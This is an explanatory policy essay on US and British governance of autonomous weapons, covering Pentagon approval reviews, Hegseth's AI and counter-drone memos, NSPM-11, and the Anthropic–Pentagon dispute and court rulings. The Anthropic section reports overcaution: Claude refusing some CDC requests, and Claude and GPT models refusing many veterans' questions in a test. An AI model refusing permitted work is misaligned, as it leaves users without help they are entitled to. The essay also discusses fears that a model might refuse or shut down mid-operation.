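For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's directive adds two reviews, each by three senior officials. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive these reviews but not the legal check.

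The officials who review and approve a type of weapon accept the risk of that type in general, but the commander who later uses one accepts the risk of using it in a particular place. The commander has less time to decide and usually hasn't seen the test data. If the officials approved the weapon for open sea and the commander uses it near a port, the commander is relying on evidence that doesn't apply there.

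On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so that suppliers could not add their own limits. The title of the relevant part includes "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", as quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

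The memo is unlikely to have repealed the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, though Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* claims that the memo "apparently removed" it. The contract clause binds suppliers, whereas the requirement binds the Pentagon's own designers and commanders through the directive. President Trump ordered an update of that directive in June, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still described the requirement as established there. Human Rights Watch could more convincingly argue that the Pentagon's new priorities weaken the requirement in practice, because officials under pressure to adopt AI quickly may give it less attention.

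The targeting doctrine revised in April is a more concrete change. It anticipates AI that starts actions while people monitor it. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military said that humans make the final calls. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said in February that it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". All of this can be true at once, because an officer who watches a screen is involved. But if the officer has too little time to step in, the people who approved the system and set its limits are the ones who accepted the risk.

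### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline fell in September at the latest, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so it is unclear whether the 2023 review procedure will survive. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

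Trump's memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is sensible for a ship's defence system, since a supplier who could switch it off could stop it from acting when it should, even from thousands of kilometres away. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

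The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which means that someone can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. A drone fails this test while its radio link is down. The Pentagon will have to decide whether preset limits can make up for that, or whether a weapon has to be controllable only while its link is working.

The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads answerable for civil liberties, including free speech and privacy. It has no equivalent provision about killing the wrong people, only a general commitment to the chain of command and the law. Finding out who accepted the risk of attacking the wrong target still requires checking the directive, the rules of engagement and the weapon's approval papers.

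### Counting delay as a risk

On 28 September, Hegseth gave officials a reason to approve new weapons against drones faster. According to ExecutiveGov, his memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, approvers must issue interim or conditional approval while the paperwork continues. Legal reviews should take ten days once the lawyers have the information they need.

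A corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, issued in November, uses the phrase "risk of inaction" for delays and denials that officials must record (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones.

The principle is right, because a working defence protects nobody while it awaits approval. Suppose a base has a 2 percent chance each month of a drone attack that would kill ten people, and a new weapon would stop it. Delaying the weapon for a three-month review would then lead to an expected 0.6 deaths. The review is worth the delay only if it finds faults that would have killed more people than that.

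But the record could easily become one-sided. An official who refuses has to explain why, while ExecutiveGov's summary mentions no such duty for an official who approves a weapon that later brings down a light aircraft. An official who wants to stay out of trouble would then approve. To compare the risks fairly, the Pentagon would need to record the harm from hasty approvals as carefully as the harm from delay.

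Hegseth also told the services to reuse one another's test results for the same threat, and not to repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves months, but the surroundings may differ even when the drone is the same. A jammer that caused no trouble on a desert range might interfere with aircraft at a base beside an airport. Under the rule, it would get a new safety review there only if reviewers treated the new location as a material change.

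If an approver doesn't respond within 30 days, the memo requires the person who made the request to notify Hegseth's office. The Pentagon can treat silence as a reason to ask someone else because it has weeks to spare. The department says the memo leaves the rules on operational use as they were, so it doesn't change who may fire.

### When a supplier refuses

The Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops Claude, disputed whether a supplier may refuse a risk that the armed forces are willing to accept. Anthropic had supplied a version of Claude for national-security users since March 2025. That autumn the Pentagon told it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

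Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. In a January email to the Pentagon, he wrote that the company based its limits on what it knew about how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

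Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which excludes a company from sensitive contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company could not agree "in good conscience".

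The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. OpenAI then signed a deal that accepted "any lawful use", according to Human Rights Watch.

Whether the restrictions amounted to a veto depends on how they could affect an operation. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare was only a promise in a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic can't enforce the promise technically and can't see how the Pentagon uses the model. A crew that broke the promise would not have lost access to the model mid-operation, though the Pentagon might have faced a legal dispute later.

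Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons for development, so his view of the risk matters beyond this case. The government later backed away from the claim. The court record shows that once a model runs on Pentagon systems, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down.

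Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But if exceptions did work as Michael described, the military would be deferring to a private company, and a crew with 80 seconds could not get an exception in time.

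The remaining worry was that Claude's training might make it refuse during an operation. The government cited an episode in 2025 in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. The CDC was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. FitzGerald and colleagues' test suggests that the hazard is real but not limited to one supplier, since the public versions of both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 refused many of the veterans' questions. A contract that allows all lawful uses doesn't remove refusals that come from training, so the buyer has to test for them.

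### What the courts decided

Two courts reviewed largely the same events under different laws and reached opposite results. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explain how the statutes differ.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
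|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for Anthropic's criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Struck down, along with the wider bans | Exclusion from Pentagon contracts upheld |

Judge Rita Lin in California thought the government's conduct showed that it did not fear sabotage. Hegseth had considered using a law meant for companies essential to national defence. The day after he signed the designation, Michael was still trading contract drafts with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close".

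In Washington, two of three judges found Hegseth's concern reasonable even if Anthropic meant no harm. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

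On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed several pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider bans.

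Neither ruling settles who ought to be able to refuse. In the system of graded hazards, developers report what could go wrong and officials decide whether to accept the risk. Hegseth argues convincingly that a company should not make that decision for a commander during an operation. But a company can reasonably decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. A refusal during contract talks is much less dangerous than a refusal in combat because it leaves the Pentagon months to find that supplier.

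Penalties for refusing could also make the approval system less reliable. If suppliers expect to lose all their government business for calling a product unfit for some use, they have a reason to keep quiet, and the officials who sign approvals will know less about the risks they are accepting. The Pentagon can reply that Anthropic was free to give a warning and went further by insisting on a binding limit, which is roughly how the appeals court saw it. The limit was also hard to judge. If "lethal autonomous warfare" covered a ship's gun in automatic mode, it would rule out a practice navies have followed for decades.

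### Proposals in Congress

The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the directive's review and human-judgment requirement into law. The draft would also require that operators be able to supervise autonomous systems, end an engagement and take manual control, and that the systems record their target selection. It would prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets.

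The most useful part may be a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If it also counted the contacts that systems handled correctly, the Pentagon could estimate error rates from real operations instead of relying on trials alone.

The draft also gives the Pentagon's independent test office the job of checking that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With fewer testers, the office could still certify weapons, but on less evidence.

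The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. Its draft would also create a separate command for robotic and autonomous systems. In October it was still uncertain whether the final act would include that provision, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

### The British approach

Britain puts more weight on naming the person responsible for the risk. In 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the review of the accident and found serious failures in how the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had managed the aircraft's safety. The ministry then introduced "duty holders", senior officers who are personally responsible for keeping the risk to life from an activity as low as reasonably practicable.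 A duty holder who thinks the risk is too high can stop the activity or pass the decision up to someone with the money or authority to reduce the risk.

A 2022 British defence ministry policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so a British commander could lawfully rely on preset limits alone. The phrase is about as flexible as the American one. Since 2024 an internal rulebook has also required senior officers across the ministry to take responsibility for how their organisations use AI.

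British courts may examine decisions to accept risk long after they are made. In 2003 a British tank in Iraq fired on another British tank and killed two of its crew. The claimants alleged that the ministry had failed to provide available equipment for telling friend from enemy. The ministry argued that the law does not let people sue over decisions made in combat. In 2013 the Supreme Court allowed the claims to proceed because that rule did not clearly cover choices about equipment and training made far from the battlefield. An official who approves a weapon's identification software years before a war may therefore have to justify the decision in court, even if nobody can sue the soldier who used the weapon.
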